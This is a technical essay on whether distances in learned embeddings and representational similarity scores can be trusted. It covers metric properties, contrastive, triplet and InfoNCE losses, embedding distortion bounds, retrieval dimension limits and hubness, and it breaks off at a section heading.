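# When Learned Distances Can Be Trusted: Testing Embeddings and Representational Similarity Scores

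## Say what the distance is supposed to show

A learned distance is a number, computed from a trained model's vectors, that represents how alike two things are, such as two words, photographs, or chatbot requests. Search engines use these distances to rank documents, and face-recognition systems use them to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Researchers who study language models also treat them as evidence about a model's concepts. If the vector for "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "teapot", perhaps the model has something like the human idea of a dog.

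Work on learned distances is older than modern neural networks. In the early 1960s, Shepard and Kruskal worked out how to place items on a map from comparisons of the form "these two are more alike than those two" (Arias-Castro, 2015, *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*). According to *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013), fitting the distance itself to examples became a field of machine learning around 2002.

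Whether a distance can be trusted depends on the claim it is used to support. A set of distances can work very well for finding the photograph most similar to a given one, even if it is useless for measuring how similar the two are.

### Vectors, metrics and cosines

An embedding maps each item to a vector, a list of d numbers, so that we can compute distances between items. A representation is the table of vectors that one layer of a model produces for n items, with one row per item and d columns.

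A distance is a metric if it obeys three rules, which *Riemannian Metric Learning* (Gruffaz and Sassen, 2025) gives in their standard form. It is zero between a point and itself and nonzero between different points. It is symmetric, so $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. These rules constrain only the numerical values of the distances. For example, the gap between two words' positions in a dictionary meets all three rules but is almost unrelated to the words' meanings. Human judgments of similarity, however, sometimes break the rules.

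The most familiar metric is Euclidean distance, $\|x-y\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$. For text, people more often use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. *nSimplex Zen* (2023), a paper on compressing high-dimensional data, lists three quantities derived from it that are all called "cosine distance": one minus the cosine, the angle itself, and the Euclidean distance between the vectors after scaling each to length 1. All three rank pairs of vectors identically but otherwise differ.

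If three vectors in a plane point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the outer two are twice as far apart as either is from the middle one when distance is measured by angle. The ratio is 3.4 for one minus the cosine (1 against 0.29) and 1.85 for normalised Euclidean distance (1.41 against 0.77). One minus the cosine is not a metric, as *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) points out. It violates the triangle inequality in this example, since 0.29 + 0.29 is less than 1. When a paper reports "cosine distance" without a formula, readers can rely on the order of the pairs but not on the ratios between their distances.

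### Where the distances come from

The simplest way to learn a distance is to keep the vectors and reweight them. Someone supplies pairs that should count as similar and pairs that should count as dissimilar, and an algorithm fits the matrix M in the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_M(x,x') = \sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}$$

M has to be positive semidefinite so that the quantity under the root is never negative. Every such M factors as $L^\top L$, which makes $d_M$ the ordinary Euclidean distance after the linear map L. The method that launched the field, which Bellet and colleagues credit to Xing and colleagues in 2002, maximizes the total distance over dissimilar pairs while keeping the total squared distance over similar pairs to at most 1. M may give some direction no weight. If it ignores the second coordinate, the points (3, 1) and (3, 8) are at distance zero, and $d_M$ is strictly a pseudo-metric,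 a distinction that Liao, Shi and colleagues (2015) draw in *Bounded-Distortion Metric Learning*. Ignoring a direction may be the right behavior for a system that should ignore the lighting in a photograph.

*Algorithms for Metric Learning via Contrastive Embeddings* (Ihara Centurion, Mohammadi and Sidiropoulos, 2019) reduces supervision by labeled pairs to two thresholds: similar pairs must be at most u apart, and dissimilar pairs at least ℓ apart. Any arrangement that meets both thresholds is a perfect solution, so the supervision doesn't specify an exact distance for any particular pair.

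Neural networks replace the linear map with a flexible one, but the supervision is much the same. The contrastive loss of Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-Y)\,D^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Y \max(0,\, m-D)^2$$

where D is the distance between the network's outputs for a pair, Y is 0 for similar pairs and 1 for dissimilar ones, and m is a margin. Similar pairs attract at any distance. Dissimilar pairs repel only while they are closer than m, and beyond it they exert no force.

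In one experiment, Hadsell and colleagues used the same images with two sets of labels, and the labels determined whether a shifted 4 was placed near the original. The images were handwritten 4s and 9s, plus copies shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. When each image was labelled as similar to its five nearest images by raw pixel distance, the learned map broke into five clusters, one for each horizontal position. When the shifted copies were also labelled as similar, copies of the same character landed close together and the grouping by position disappeared.

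A triplet loss works on three items at once. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition network on an anchor photograph a, a positive p of the same person, and a negative n of someone else, with every output vector f(·) scaled to length 1. The loss for one triplet is

$$\max\left(0,\; \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

with the margin α set to 0.2. Put the anchor at (1, 0), the positive at (0.8, 0.6) and the negative at (0.8, −0.6). Both squared distances are 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, so the loss is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2 and training pushes the negative away. Once the negative reaches (0.6, −0.8), its squared distance from the anchor is 0.8, the sum is −0.2, and the loss is zero. At (−1, 0), on the far side of the circle, the squared distance is 4 and the loss is still zero. A near-lookalike and a person with no resemblance at all can therefore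 sit anywhere beyond the margin, in either order, at no cost.

Schroff and colleagues write in their abstract that distances "directly correspond to a measure of face similarity". The loss enforces only that photographs of one person lie nearer to each other than to photographs of anyone else. Their 99.63% accuracy on the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark is strong evidence for that separation, but little evidence that the distances measure how much different people look alike.

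Text-embedding models commonly use a relative of these losses, InfoNCE. In the recipe of *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), training starts from a language model, averages its last-layer vectors over a text, and raises the cosine similarity between a query and its matching passage relative to other passages:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_p/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Here $s_p$ is the similarity to the matching passage, the sum runs over all the candidates including the match, and τ is a temperature, which *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), an embedding model, sets to 0.02. The loss depends only on the gaps between similarities to the same query. At that temperature, a match at 0.8 with a single rival at 0.7 gives a loss of log(1 + e⁻⁵), about 0.007, and so does a match at 0.3 with a single rival at 0.2.

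Many of the distances that people argue about come from models that were not trained to produce distances. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) get a concept's vector from a language model by putting the word into a sentence such as "Thinking of the following concept: dog." They then record the hidden state, the vector of activations at a chosen layer, at the word's position, and average if the model splits the word into several tokens. The researcher chooses both the sentence and the layer. When Hu and colleagues changed the sentence to bring out a word's sensory properties or a typical situation, each concept moved in its own direction and by its own amount. If all the concepts had moved by the same vector, the Euclidean distances between them would not have changed. Words with many close relatives tended to move less than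 others (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models they tabulate). A description of the distance between "dog" and "salmon" in a given model is therefore incomplete unless it includes the prompt and the layer.

### Four claims

Write δ for the intended dissimilarity, whether that means steps in a taxonomy or the judgments of a panel of people, and d for the learned distance. Someone who cites d may be making any of these claims:

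- The neighbour claim: for each item, the items closest to it under d are the ones closest to it under δ.
- The order claim: d ranks pairs as δ does, so that A is closer to B than to C when it should be. In its full form this covers pairs with no item in common.
- The distance claim: d equals δ up to a common scale, so that twice as far means twice as different.
- The use claim: the model acts on the distinctions that the distances show.

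The distance claim implies the order claim, and the order claim implies the neighbour claim. The reverse implications do not hold in general, but order can determine distance up to scale in one case. Arias-Castro proved that if the items are points that fill a region of fixed dimension ever more densely, and every comparison "i is closer to j than to k" is correct, then the positions are also correct in the limit, up to rotation, reflection, shift and scale. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) extends this result to points on a unit sphere compared by cosine similarity.

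A few hundred words in a space of several thousand dimensions are far from that limit. *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) cites as well known that n items can satisfy any set of distance comparisons in n − 2 dimensions. Suppose each item gets its own extra coordinate, equal to s for that item and zero for all others. Every squared distance between different items rises by 2s², so the order of the pairs stays the same. But as s grows, the ratio between any two of these distances approaches 1. A representation with many dimensions can therefore rank every pair correctly while the ratios between its distances carry almost no information.

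### Animal, dog, salmon, eagle

Four concepts are enough to pull the claims apart. In a simple taxonomy *dog*, *salmon* and *eagle* each hang one step below *animal*, so the intended distance is 1 between *animal* and any of the three, and 2 between any two of the three. (Euclidean space cannot hold even this tree without distortion, that is, without stretching some distances more than others.)

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) provides a realistic example of a learned distance. It studies word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on which words appear near it in text. For a taxonomy of organisms that includes *animal*, *bird* and *fish*, Nava and Wyart modelled the inner product of two words t steps apart as $f(t) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235t}$. Since $\|x-y\|^2 = 2f(0) - 2f(t)$, words one step apart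 lie at distance 1.67 and words two steps apart at 1.90. The last column of the table is invented, for contrast.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Distance from the fitted curve | Invented distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal–dog | 1 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| animal–eagle | 1 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| animal–salmon | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| dog–eagle | 2 | 1.90 | 1.4 |
| dog–salmon | 2 | 1.90 | 1.6 |
| eagle–salmon | 2 | 1.90 | 1.6 |

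With the fitted curve, *animal* is the nearest neighbour of each of the other three, and every one-step pair is closer than every two-step pair, so the neighbour and order claims both hold. The distance claim fails, because the ratio that should be 2 is 1.14. Anyone who took the distances at face value would conclude that *dog* is almost as far from *animal* as it is from *salmon*. With the invented distance, *animal* is still the nearest neighbour of each of the other three, but the order claim fails too, because *dog* and *eagle* (1.4) are closer than *animal* and *salmon* (1.5).

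No table like this one could establish the use claim, because checking it requires intervening on the model. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the formal account of concepts as directions in a model's vector space to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. As Nava and Wyart describe that framework, a direction counts as a concept because of how the output changes when someone steers the model along it. Steering from bird to fish, for example, should change which kind of animal the output is about without changing the probability that it is about an animal.

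Nava and Wyart also give a reason not to infer that a model uses a hierarchy from the shape of its vectors. They proved that if words closer in a taxonomy co-occur more often, the main directions of variation among the word vectors split the tree from coarse to fine, separating plants from animals before birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B language model uses to score its next word. A table of word2vec vectors doesn't do anything that a concept of *animal* could guide, so tree-like geometry can come from co-occurrence alone. Gemma may still use the hierarchy when it answers questions, but the distances can't show whether it does.

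### What each use needs

Search needs only the neighbour claim, because returning the right ten documents is enough, whatever the distances to them. Face verification needs the full order claim, because a system that accepts every pair below a single threshold compares pairs with no photograph in common. Each term of the triplet loss, by contrast, compares only two pairs that share an anchor. The claim that clustering needs depends on the algorithm. Single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest, uses only the order of the distances, whereas k-means averages squared distances and so relies on their sizes. A map of concepts needs the distance claim, because readers will judge the gaps by eye. *Giga-Embeddings* ends its training with a stage that combines retrieval, classification, clustering and semantic similarity, so people may use the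 same cosine score to support several of these claims at once.

An audit of what a model means by a word requires a use claim, the most demanding kind. Suppose a company instructs a model to refuse requests that would harm animals, and an auditor wants to know whether the rule covers salmon. A short distance between *salmon* and *animal* is a reason to expect that it does, but the auditor still has to find out whether the model treats salmon as animals when it responds to a request.

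Once the claim is fixed, the remaining checks run roughly from those that can refute it on paper to those that need new experiments. The first is whether the space can hold the intended structure at all. The next are whether training determines the distances or leaves them free, and whether the distance works on items and relations absent from training. If the evidence is a comparison between two representations, the choice of score matters, because common ones such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignore different things. It is also necessary to check what result chance alone would give, whether a few directions or points drive the result, and whether the inputs separate the intended feature from others that usually occur with it. Finally, a claim about human concepts has to be tested against human judgments, and a claim about use requires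 an experiment on the model's behaviour.

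## Check whether the space can hold the structure

No model can produce vectors with certain sets of distances between them. If the intended distances form such a set, training cannot make the distance claim true, although the order or neighbour claim may still be true. Checking this is an easy place to start because it takes only the intended distances, the number of dimensions and some geometry.

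### A hub and its leaves

For a map f from items to vectors, the stretch of a pair is its distance between vectors divided by its intended distance δ. Distortion is the largest stretch over the smallest:

$$\operatorname{distortion}(f) = \frac{\max_{x \ne y}\ \|f(x)-f(y)\|/\delta(x,y)}{\min_{x \ne y}\ \|f(x)-f(y)\|/\delta(x,y)}$$

As an example, Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024), in *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers*, flatten the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) onto a line at 0, 2 and 1. The first two points stay 2 apart, but the other two distances shrink from √2 to 1, so the distortion is √2, about 1.41.

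That example loses a dimension, but the taxonomy from the previous section doesn't fit even with unlimited dimensions. Its hub, *animal*, is 1 from each of three leaves, *dog*, *salmon* and *eagle*, and the leaves are 2 from each other. Since *dog* and *salmon* are 2 apart and *animal* is 1 from both, *animal* has to be exactly halfway between them. It also has to be halfway between *dog* and *eagle*. But then *salmon* and *eagle* are the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

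The best compromise puts the leaves at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the hub in the centre. If the hub is 1 from each corner, the corners are √3 apart instead of 2, and the distortion is 2/√3, about 1.15. To see that nothing does better, write h for the hub's vector and $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for the leaves. In any number of dimensions,

$$\sum_{i<j}\|x_i-x_j\|^2 \;=\; 3\sum_i \|x_i-h\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_i (x_i-h)\Big\|^2 \;\le\; 3\sum_i \|x_i-h\|^2$$

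If we scale the map so that the smallest stretch is 1 and the largest is D, the left side is at least 3 × 2² = 12 and the right side is at most 9D², so D ≥ √(12/9) = 2/√3. With k leaves, the same argument gives D ≥ √(2(k−1)/k). This lower bound never exceeds √2, and it is only a little higher for a category with a hundred members (about 1.41) than for one with three (about 1.15).

A cycle of four points also can't fit in Euclidean space without distortion. Suppose each of the four seasons is one step from the seasons next to it and two steps from the one opposite. For any four points in Euclidean space, the squares of the two diagonals add up to no more than the squares of the four sides. If the embedding shrinks no distance and stretches none by more than a factor of D, each diagonal is at least 2 and each side is at most D. Then 2 × 4 ≤ 4D², so the distortion D is at least √2, which an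 ordinary square achieves.

These floors separate the distortion that geometry makes unavoidable from the distortion the model adds. On the four concepts, the distances from Nava and Wyart's fitted curve (1.67 for one step and 1.90 for two) have a distortion of 1.76, while geometry requires only 1.15.

A tree can also fit exactly if the distances are squared. Give every link in the tree its own axis, and place each item at the sum of the axes on its path from the root. *Animal* is at the origin, *dog* at (1, 0, 0), *salmon* at (0, 1, 0) and *eagle* at (0, 0, 1). The squared distance is then exactly 1 from *animal* to each of the others, and 2 between any two of the others. Hewitt and Manning used squared distances in 2019 when they looked for the grammatical trees of sentences in a language model's vectors. For Nava and Wyart's curve, squaring lowers the distortion to 1.55, but it also lowers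 the floor to 1, so the distortion is still above the floor. Anyone who reports a tree in a model's vectors should state whether the distances are squared.

### A test for any table of distances

Schoenberg's criterion, from 1935, settles the question for any table of intended distances. The items fit exactly in some Euclidean space if and only if

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, \delta_{ij}^2 \le 0 \quad\text{for all weights with}\quad \sum_i c_i = 0$$

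If any set of weights gives a positive total, the items do not fit. The weights (−3, 1, 1, 1) show this for the hub and its leaves. The three hub-leaf pairs, each counted twice, contribute 2 × 3 × (−3) × 1 = −18, and the three leaf-leaf pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 1 × 4 = 24. The total is 6, so no exact placement exists.

You can test the criterion without guessing weights by computing $B = -\tfrac12 J \Delta J$, where Δ is the matrix of squared distances and multiplying by J on both sides subtracts the row and column means. The criterion holds exactly when B has no negative eigenvalues, and the number of positive eigenvalues is then the number of dimensions the items need. Classical multidimensional scaling, the standard way to draw a map from a table of distances, uses the eigenvectors of B as coordinates and discards those with negative eigenvalues. For the hub and leaves, the eigenvalues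 are 2, 2, 0 and −0.25. Using the two positive ones gives the same triangle as before, with the leaves exactly 2 apart and the hub 1.15 from each.

If the intended dissimilarities break the triangle inequality, no metric space can hold them exactly. *On Low Distortion Embeddings of Statistical Distance Measures into Low Dimensional Spaces* (Bhattacharya, Kar and Pal, 2009) proves that if a detour is only a fraction λ as long as the direct route, the distortion is at least 1/λ. In the previous section's example with one minus the cosine, the detour had length 0.59 and the direct route had length 1, so any true metric has to distort those values by at least 1.7. Likewise, if people rate A and B as 1 apart, B and C as 1 apart, and A and C as 3 apart, the distortion is at least 1.5.

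### Larger structures

Bourgain proved in 1985 that any n items with any metric fit into Euclidean space with distortion of order log n. This bound grows slowly with n, but its actual values are too large to certify an embedding. In the explicit version that Kratsios and colleagues derive, the bound for 1,000 items is 672, even with unlimited dimensions.

The growth rate is still the best possible, as Linial, London and Rabinovich showed in 1995 using expander graphs. These are sparse networks in which every group of up to half the nodes has many links to the rest. In a million-node network with three links per node, most pairs are at least 18 links apart, because too few nodes can be reached in 17. But in Euclidean space, an inequality like the one for four points limits the average distance between an expander's nodes to a fixed multiple of the typical link length. An embedding therefore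 has to make the links too long or the other distances too short. A taxonomy is not an expander, but a web of loose associations, where each word links to a few words from unrelated areas, might be, since random sparse networks usually are.

Trees are far easier to embed in Euclidean space. Bourgain showed in 1986 that complete binary trees need distortion of order √(log log n), and Matoušek showed in 1999 that every tree can be embedded with distortion of at most that order. Going from a thousand nodes to a million raises √(log log n) by about 17%. Euclidean space can therefore represent a taxonomy reasonably well given enough dimensions, and a large distortion comes mostly from the model or its training.

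Hyperbolic space does better with far fewer dimensions. The circumference of a hyperbolic circle grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. Sarkar proved in 2011 that any tree fits in the hyperbolic plane with distortion arbitrarily close to 1 if the links are long enough. For example, if the leaves are at hyperbolic distance R from the hub, 120 degrees apart, the distance between two leaves is about 2R − 0.29 for large R. The shortfall of 0.29 stays fixed as R grows, so the distortion falls from 1.03 at R = 5 to 1.015 at R = 10.

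This requires high numerical precision. In the usual disc model of the hyperbolic plane, a point at distance r from the centre is about $2e^{-r}$ from the rim. With links of length 5, a node eight levels down has r = 40, and double-precision arithmetic rounds it onto the rim. Sala, De Sa, Gu and Ré worked out this trade-off in 2018. With high-precision arithmetic, their two-dimensional hyperbolic embedding of WordNet, a large hand-built taxonomy of English words, scored 0.989 on a measure of whether linked words are near each other. An earlier hyperbolic embedding, trained by gradient descent in 200 dimensions, scored 0.87, so the shape of the space was not what limited its score.

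If the items are already Euclidean vectors, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma shows how far one can cut the number of dimensions. As Bhattacharya and colleagues state it, n points in any number of dimensions can be mapped into on the order of ε⁻² log n dimensions with distortion at most 1 + ε. A random projection is enough, and it also preserves inner products between unit vectors up to a small additive error. By the standard proof, about 768 dimensions suffice to keep every squared distance among 1,000 points within 30% of its original value, even if the points started with a million dimensions. For 10%, the same proof gives almost 6,000. The lemma does not apply to the hub and leaves because their distances are not Euclidean.

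### A thousand points on a page

Suppose 1,000 items are all equally dissimilar, as unrelated items in a high-dimensional space roughly are. (Networks trained to classify also tend to space their classes equally.) The items fit exactly in 999 dimensions but not in two, and a packing argument shows how much a two-dimensional map must distort their distances.

If the drawing is scaled so that the closest two points are 1 apart and the farthest two are D apart, then discs of radius ½ around the 1,000 points do not overlap, and they all lie within D + ½ of any chosen point. Comparing areas gives 1,000 × ¼ ≤ (D + ½)², so D is at least 15.3. All the intended distances were equal, so D is the distortion. Using the fact that a circle has the largest area of any shape with a given diameter raises the bound to 30.6. Arranging the points in a round honeycomb gives a distortion of about 33, so the bound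 cannot be raised much further. A reader who takes such a drawing literally will think that some pairs are thirty times as different as others, when all pairs are equally different.

Biologists have publicly debated whether two dimensions can hold the structure of their data. They routinely measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, then plot the cells in the plane with t-SNE or UMAP, two methods designed to keep each point's neighbours nearby. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter compared such plots with the original data and found large changes in the distances between and within cell types and in which cells were neighbours. They also built a method that fits the cells to any chosen outline and used it to draw them as an elephant, which did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on their distance measures.

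In their 2024 reply, *The Art of Seeing the Elephant in the Room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak agreed that the plots do not preserve high-dimensional distances, but objected to the choice of measures. When they scored how well each plot kept a cell's neighbours and its type, t-SNE and UMAP did much better than the elephant. I think the plots are evidence for rough claims about neighbours, but not for claims about distance. A reader can fairly point at a cluster and ask what its members share, but the size of a cluster or the gap between two clusters is not evidence of anything until someone checks it in the original space.

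### The worst pair and the average pair

Distortion depends only on the most stretched pair and the least stretched pair. A set of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, and if one of them is placed a hundred times too close, the distortion is at least 100 even when all the others are perfect. Average distortion, the mean stretch after a suitable rescaling, is much less strict. Abraham, Bartal and Neiman proved in 2006 that any finite metric fits in Euclidean space with average distortion below a fixed constant, however many items there are.

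But the average can hide errors in the pairs that matter most. If all the nodes of the million-node expander are placed at equal distances from each other, nearly every pair is about right, because nearly every pair in the network is about the same number of links apart. Directly linked nodes, however, end up about twenty times too far apart. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, neighbour pairs are only about 1% of all pairs, so they barely affect the average. It is better to report the stretch separately for near, intermediate and far pairs.

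Liao and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion of a learned linear metric, the Mahalanobis distance with matrix M, is the condition number of M, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. This applies to squared distances, and the distortion of ordinary distances is the square root. If M weights the first coordinate by 100 and the second by 1, a unit step has length 10 along the first and 1 along the second, so the distortion is 10. Distortion is not an error in itself, since training is meant to change the input distances. But Liao and colleagues also prove that their guarantee for performance on new data weakens as the distortion grows, so their method caps the condition number during training.

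Checking whether "similar" and "dissimilar" labels fit a space can be harder than checking exact distances. Ihara Centurion and colleagues prove that when every pair has a label, a fast algorithm can decide whether the items fit on a line. For the plane the problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is likely to exist. Their algorithms for the plane satisfy most of the labels, with a little slack in the thresholds.

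### Which sets of neighbours a vector can retrieve

The number of dimensions also limits which sets of neighbours are possible. In a search system, each document and each query has a vector, and the system returns the k documents with the highest inner product with the query. If 46 documents lie on a circle and k is 2, the top two documents for any query are next to each other on the circle. Queries can therefore retrieve only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

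Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) generalized this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Their argument uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest rank of any real matrix with the same signs. Inner products of d-dimensional vectors form a matrix of rank at most d, and subtracting a cut-off from each row adds at most 1 to the rank. So an embedding that ranks every relevant document above every irrelevant one needs at least the sign rank minus one dimensions, and as many dimensions as the sign rank are always enough. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any fixed dimension there are tables that no embedding can rank correctly.

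Weller and colleagues tested how many documents an embedding of a given dimension can handle. They left out the language model and optimised the vectors directly on the correct answers. They required every pair of documents to be the top two results for some query, and added documents until the optimiser failed. The number of documents at which it failed followed a cubic curve in the dimension. Extrapolated far beyond the small dimensions they tested, the curve gives about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

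That extrapolation doesn't measure a limit of the space. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, set out an older construction that retrieves every set of k documents in 2k + 1 dimensions, however many documents there are. Give document number t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). The inner product with a query is then a polynomial in t, with the query's entries as coefficients. To retrieve documents 3 and 7, use the coefficients of

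$$-(t-2.5)(t-3.5)(t-6.5)(t-7.5)$$

which is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Five dimensions are therefore enough for all pairs, and 1,024 are enough for all sets of up to 511 documents.

The catch is the margin. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the margin is m if relevant documents score at least m above the cut-off and the rest at least m below it. For 46 documents and k = 2, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee for this construction is about 10⁻⁸, which is too small for ordinary single-precision numbers. A later bound from Weller and colleagues takes the margin into account:

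$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/m)}$$

For a million documents, k = 10 and a margin of 0.1, this requires at least 52 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the best achievable margin is about 1/(2√k), and that dimensions of order k log(n/k) are necessary and sufficient to get within a constant factor of it. For small k, ordinary embeddings have more than enough dimensions by these results.

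They also reran the free-vector experiment. The required dimension again grew with the number of documents under InfoNCE, the loss Weller and colleagues used, but it stayed close to 5 under a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The cubic curve seems to describe what can be found by optimizing InfoNCE.

Single vectors cannot practically represent some patterns of relevance. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of patterns for which the dimension of single vectors must grow exponentially, while systems that keep several vectors per text need only polynomial size. These patterns lack the small, fixed number of relevant documents per query that makes the polynomial trick work.

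### LIMIT

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a plain-English version of the all-pairs problem. It has 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has two correct documents, all drawn from the same 46. The embedding models of 2025 struggled to get 20% of the correct documents into their first 100 results. When they searched only those 46 documents, the best model got less than 60% of the correct ones into its first two results. BM25, a classic method that matches words, was close to perfect on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly.

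Sign rank can't explain these numbers, because Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-document version into 12 dimensions with free vectors, and the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. Unfamiliar data doesn't explain them either, since training on similar queries raised the share of correct documents found in the first ten results only from near zero to 2.8%. BM25, however, handles synonyms poorly. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the Qwen3 embedding model.

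In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) located the failure more precisely by freezing the document vectors and searching for the best possible query vector for each query. This means looking for a direction along which every correct document scores above every incorrect one. On nearly all of 20 datasets, the vectors they found retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents, while the query vectors that trained models produced rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model answered its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new ones. A fine-tuned model with several vectors per text found 99.8%.

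I would be cautious about the 95%, because Wikum and colleagues fit each ideal query vector to the answer it is supposed to retrieve.

A space with hundreds of dimensions leaves a lot of freedom for that, so a high ceiling shows that the documents are separable, but not that their arrangement makes sense. The gap still rules out the document vectors as the main obstacle. Wikum and colleagues prove that learning itself can be the obstacle. They construct a search task that a small neural network could solve perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance on it.

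### Crowded distances and popular neighbours

High dimension creates a different problem, because distances between unrelated items become nearly equal. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the distance between two random points is about 1/√(2d) of its mean. This ratio is 52% in two dimensions and about 2.5% in 768. Real embeddings vary along fewer directions than they have coordinates, so their distances spread out more than this, but they still tend to become more equal as dimension increases.

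The crowding can be severe within a single subject. *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark built from patents on chemical formulations, tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which gave nearly every passage a moderate similarity to every query. The embeddings captured the subject, but the right passage ranked first for only 0.3% of queries.

Using fewer dimensions would not help, because chance matches then become stronger. Among a thousand random vectors in 64 dimensions, the best match to a query has a cosine of about 0.38, and among a million it is about 0.55. In 768 dimensions, the figures are 0.11 and 0.17. This fits the earlier finding, summarised in *With Argus Eyes* (2026), that low-dimensional vectors produce more false positives as an index grows. A distance that worked on a small test collection may therefore fail on a large one.

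Crowding also produces hubs in a second sense, items that appear in very many neighbour lists. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović described the effect in *Hubs in Space* (2010). Let $N_k(x)$ be the number of items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average is always k, but in high dimension a few items have very large counts and many have a count of zero. This happens because items near the centre of the data are slightly closer to all the others. In 768 dimensions, a point whose squared length is 10% below average is about 2.5% closer than usual to everything else. That difference is a full standard deviation of the distances, so the point ranks ahead of many others in many neighbour lists. In two dimensions, where distances vary much more, being 2.5% closer would hardly matter.

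A hub of this kind can be mistaken for a learned category. If *animal* is the nearest neighbour of *dog*, *salmon* and *eagle*, the model may have learned a category, or *animal* may be near the centre and also be the nearest neighbour of unrelated words such as *teapot*. Hubs also affect how much two sets of neighbour lists overlap by chance.

### What to compute first

Testing a distance claim starts with the eigenvalues of B for the intended distances. If some are clearly negative, a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex optimisation, will find the least distortion possible with no limit on the number of dimensions, as Linial, London and Rabinovich showed. The next step is to compare the embedding's own distortion with that minimum and to check the stretch of near pairs separately. If B has more positive eigenvalues than the space has dimensions, the exact distances won't fit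 even when no eigenvalues are negative.

To check a neighbour claim, researchers can compare the number of items, the size of the neighbour lists and the margin that the stored precision can support with the bounds above. If the index is frozen, they can fit the best query vectors as Wikum and colleagues did, then repeat the fit with randomly chosen documents as the "correct" ones. If the random documents are just as easy to retrieve, a high ceiling is not evidence that the embeddings capture meaning.

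The next step is to examine the vectors themselves by computing the standard deviation of the distances as a share of their mean and listing the items with the largest $N_k$. The effective rank is also useful because it estimates how many dimensions the vectors really use. It equals $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is each singular value of the table of vectors divided by the sum of all the singular values. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. In *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025), effective rank was the best single geometric predictor of an embedding model's search performance, but its correlation with performance was only 0.47.

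## Check whether training fixes the distances

Even if a space can represent the intended structure, training may not determine the distances. Suppose two settings of a model's parameters fit the training data equally well, but *dog* and *salmon* are close together under one and far apart under the other. The data then give no reason to prefer either distance. A quantity is identifiable if every setting that fits the data equally well gives it the same value, and many learned distances are not identifiable.

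*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a simple example of training that doesn't fix the distances between vectors. A classifier turns each photograph into a vector and passes the vector to an output layer. If we add a coordinate that records the photograph's brightness and give it zero weight in the output layer, every prediction stays the same, but the vectors for two photographs of the same dog in different light may now be far apart. More generally, Sevetlidis proves that predictions determine a property of the vectors only if every allowed way of splitting the same predictor into vectors and output layer has that property.

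### Stretching a coordinate

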